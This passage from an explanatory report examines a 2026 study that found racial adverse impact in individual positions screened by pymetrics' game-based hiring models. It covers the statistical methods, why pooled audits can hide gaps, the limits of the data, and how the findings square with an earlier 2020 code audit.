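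They first pooled all the positions, as pymetrics had done in its own research, and like pymetrics found no ratio below 0.8. They then tested each position separately, because the US guidelines on employee selection addressed adverse impact in particular jobs.

| Measure | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate over all positions (White applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
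| Overall impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| The group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| Members of the group who applied to at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |

The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions that the researchers could test, not of all 1,746. Summaries have also confused the last two rows. Stanford University (2026) reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to such jobs. The correct figure is 31%, and 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to those jobs.

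A position counted only if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Repeated tests raise false alarms here, as they do in monthly monitoring. Even if every model treated the groups alike, 772 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 39 significant gaps, though not all would have a ratio below 0.8.

The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the positions, lowest first, by the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. With 100 positions, the limit on this probability is 0.0005 for the first, 0.001 for the second, and so on up to 0.05 for the last. The researchers find the last position that meets its limit, then count it and all those above it as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of the significant results should be false alarms.

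Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants and 75 (8.5%) on Asian applicants. The corrected figures are better for judging how common the problem was. But an employer that uses one model for one job has only one test to consider, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that the uncorrected result may matter just as much to an investigator.

The correction also makes it harder to detect gaps in positions with few applicants. The 82 positions received an average of about 490 applications from Black applicants, while the other tested positions received at most about 170. Some of the positions with fewer applicants probably had real gaps that the test could not confirm.

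### How an overall ratio hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs, and 100 people from each of two groups apply for each job.

| Job | Selected in group A | Selected in group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 for group B |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 for group A |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule in each job, but the gaps cancel out when the jobs are combined, so the vendor can truthfully report a ratio of 1.0. Applicants from group B are still at a disadvantage for the warehouse job. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, used a similar example when she spoke to Smith (2026) for *Q&A* and said it was roughly the pattern they had found.

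Cancellation is probably not the main explanation for the pymetrics figures, though. Only 4 positions showed adverse impact on White applicants, so full reversals like the one in the table were rare. Pooling can also hide a large gap in some jobs when the other jobs have little or no gap, as it can in New York's audits.

According to the study, Black applicants to the 82 positions would have received 11,513 more recommendations if the models had selected them at the same rate as the most selected group. Dividing that by their 39,986 applications gives an average gap of about 29 percentage points. If there were no gap in any other position, the average gap across all applications from Black applicants would be about 7.5 points. Measured against the overall rate of 58.3% for White applicants, the ratio would be about 0.87, which passes comfortably.

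Even grouping similar jobs can hide adverse impact. When the researchers combined positions into broad occupations such as management and sales, the low ratios disappeared everywhere except in architecture and engineering. In computing and mathematics, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact even after the correction.

### How far to trust the 2026 figures

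Race is missing for about 60% of the applicants. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it, so for some positions there may be none. Gerchick and colleagues' worst-case method is useless with this much data missing. If everyone of unknown race were Black, the overall selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from about 3% to 97%.

Bommasani and colleagues expect that their results understate the total harm, because they could not count affected applicants who did not state their race or test positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated it. This is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't.

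The results also do not show that 82 employers broke the law. Many of the applicants were outside the United States, and London was the most common city, so American law would not have covered every position. Where it applied, an employer might still have had a business defence, and the researchers had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the job.

The researchers were more independent of pymetrics than the 2020 team in one respect, because their published data agreement provides for no payment. The company had 30 days to review a paper before publication and could ask for another 30 days to file patents. It could require the removal of confidential information, but it could not veto or edit the findings.

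Other terms of the agreement make the results hard to check. They barred the researchers from sharing the data and required them to delete it within 24 hours of the agreement's end on 31 December 2025. Anyone who now wants to repeat the analysis would need pymetrics to supply the records again.

### Why both findings can be true

The 2020 auditors examined whether pymetrics' code tested models for bias before release, on a reference group, as the company said it did. The 2026 researchers measured what happened to real applicants. A model can pass the pre-release test and still show bias among real applicants, even if the code has no errors.

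Suppose a model selects 50% of group A and 45% of group B in the reference group, a ratio of 0.90. The employer recruits many of its group A applicants through an internship programme, where they have picked up the habits of current staff, and the model selects 65% of all group A applicants. Group B's applicants resemble the reference group, and the model still selects 45% of them. The ratio among real applicants is therefore 0.69.

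The auditors saw this danger and warned that the reference group included only people who had chosen to state their sex and ethnicity, and that it came from whatever jobs pymetrics had handled before. As evidence that its players were diverse, the company replied that they came from 191 countries and that its models covered 16 of 23 major occupational groups. But a diverse reference group may still not resemble the people who apply for one job at one bank.

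The way the software selected a model may have added to the difference. It chose features partly for their impact ratio in the reference group, so the ratio was likely to be slightly better in that group than among new people. With 10,000 people divided equally among five ethnic groups, the chance error in a ratio is only about 0.03, so this selection effect could make a borderline model pass but could not explain gaps of 29 points.

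The gaps could also have come from models that the auditors never claimed to cover. The 2026 data include customised models, models built long before the audit and models built up to two years after it. An employee might also have released a model without running the test, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

Dan Jurafsky, another of the 2026 researchers, told Stanford University that "we don't know what is causing these disparities". Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a stand-in for race, and adds that the employees used to train the system may not have been a diverse group. Both explanations are plausible, but she told Smith that the study contains no causal evidence.

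### What a broader audit could have caught

The audit's most important omission was back-testing. Pymetrics said that it retested models on real applicants and replaced those that failed. Wilson and colleagues treat this safeguard as a reasonable answer to their doubts about the reference group, but they had only the company's account of it.

They could have checked it against the company's own rules. Their final report quotes a pymetrics procedure in which staff select the data for one position and location, calculate the impact ratios, test them for significance, and repeat this for every other position and location. The 2026 researchers did almost the same thing. An auditor could have picked 20 live models at random, recalculated the ratios and asked what pymetrics had done about any failures. If 10.62% of the live models had adverse impact on Black applicants, the auditor would have had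 an 89% chance of picking at least one of those models. The real chance in summer 2020 would have been lower, because many positions did not yet have enough applicants for a reliable test.

The 2026 results do not prove that pymetrics neglected its back-tests. It might have found and replaced some of the failing models, and the earlier applicants would still appear in the data. The company's records of withdrawn models could show whether it did, but neither team reports examining them.

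The auditors had agreed to leave out combinations of sex and race, but these also mattered. In 2026, 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and the figure for Black men was 35%. Part of the increase over 26% comes from the method, because comparing a group with the most selected of several smaller groups tends to give lower ratios. Testing by sex alone would have revealed little, since only 17 positions showed adverse impact on women and one on men.

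The 2020 auditors had the code but not the results for real applicants. The 2026 researchers had such results but could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they could not say whether a less discriminatory model would have served an employer equally well. An auditor with both kinds of access could take a failing position, rebuild its model with a different set of employees or a reference group closer to the real applicants, and see whether the gap shrinks. The auditor would also need evidence on whether the games predict job performance. The 2020 team saw a confidential presentation on this and urged pymetrics to publish the results.

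Even a thorough audit of a single employer would also miss that some applicants were rejected for every position they applied to, more often than chance would predict. Pymetrics stored each applicant's games for up to 330 days and reused them for other jobs, and 42 of its models served more than one company. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the four decisions had been independent, at the average rejection rate of 42%, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. The pattern continued among people who applied to ten positions, 4% of whom were recommended for none, though there were only 522 people in this group.

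To see whether these people were simply unsuitable, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models. Each could therefore have passed the screening for some jobs, but someone who applied to only a few could be rejected every time for much the same reason.

### The company's response

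Harver, which bought pymetrics in 2022, did not respond when Lichtenberg (2026) asked for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*. Marketplace's reporters could not reach pymetrics either, according to *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*. The data agreement allowed the company to start repairs if the findings were negative and to have those repairs described in the publication, but the published paper mentions none.

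The company's yearly audits for New York City's law are the closest thing to a public defence, although they were not replies to the study. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) gave pymetrics an overall pass on data from 2022, a year the study also covers. Pymetrics ran the tests itself, and the auditor checked its methods and evidence. The ratios were 0.92 for both Black and Asian applicants, with many jobs pooled. Like the 2020 audit, this one could be accurate and still miss the gaps in individual positions.

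A later audit by the same firm, published with pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, covers 2024. In the pooled figures, Black applicants had the highest selection rate of any group large enough to count, and the ratio for Asian applicants was 0.91. The models may have improved, or the mix of jobs may have changed. In the introduction, the company calls its tools "fair and unbiased", but a few pages later the auditor states that it did not certify the model as free of bias. Neither audit summary gives ratios for individual positions, so an employer would have to ask Harver for the ratios for its own jobs.
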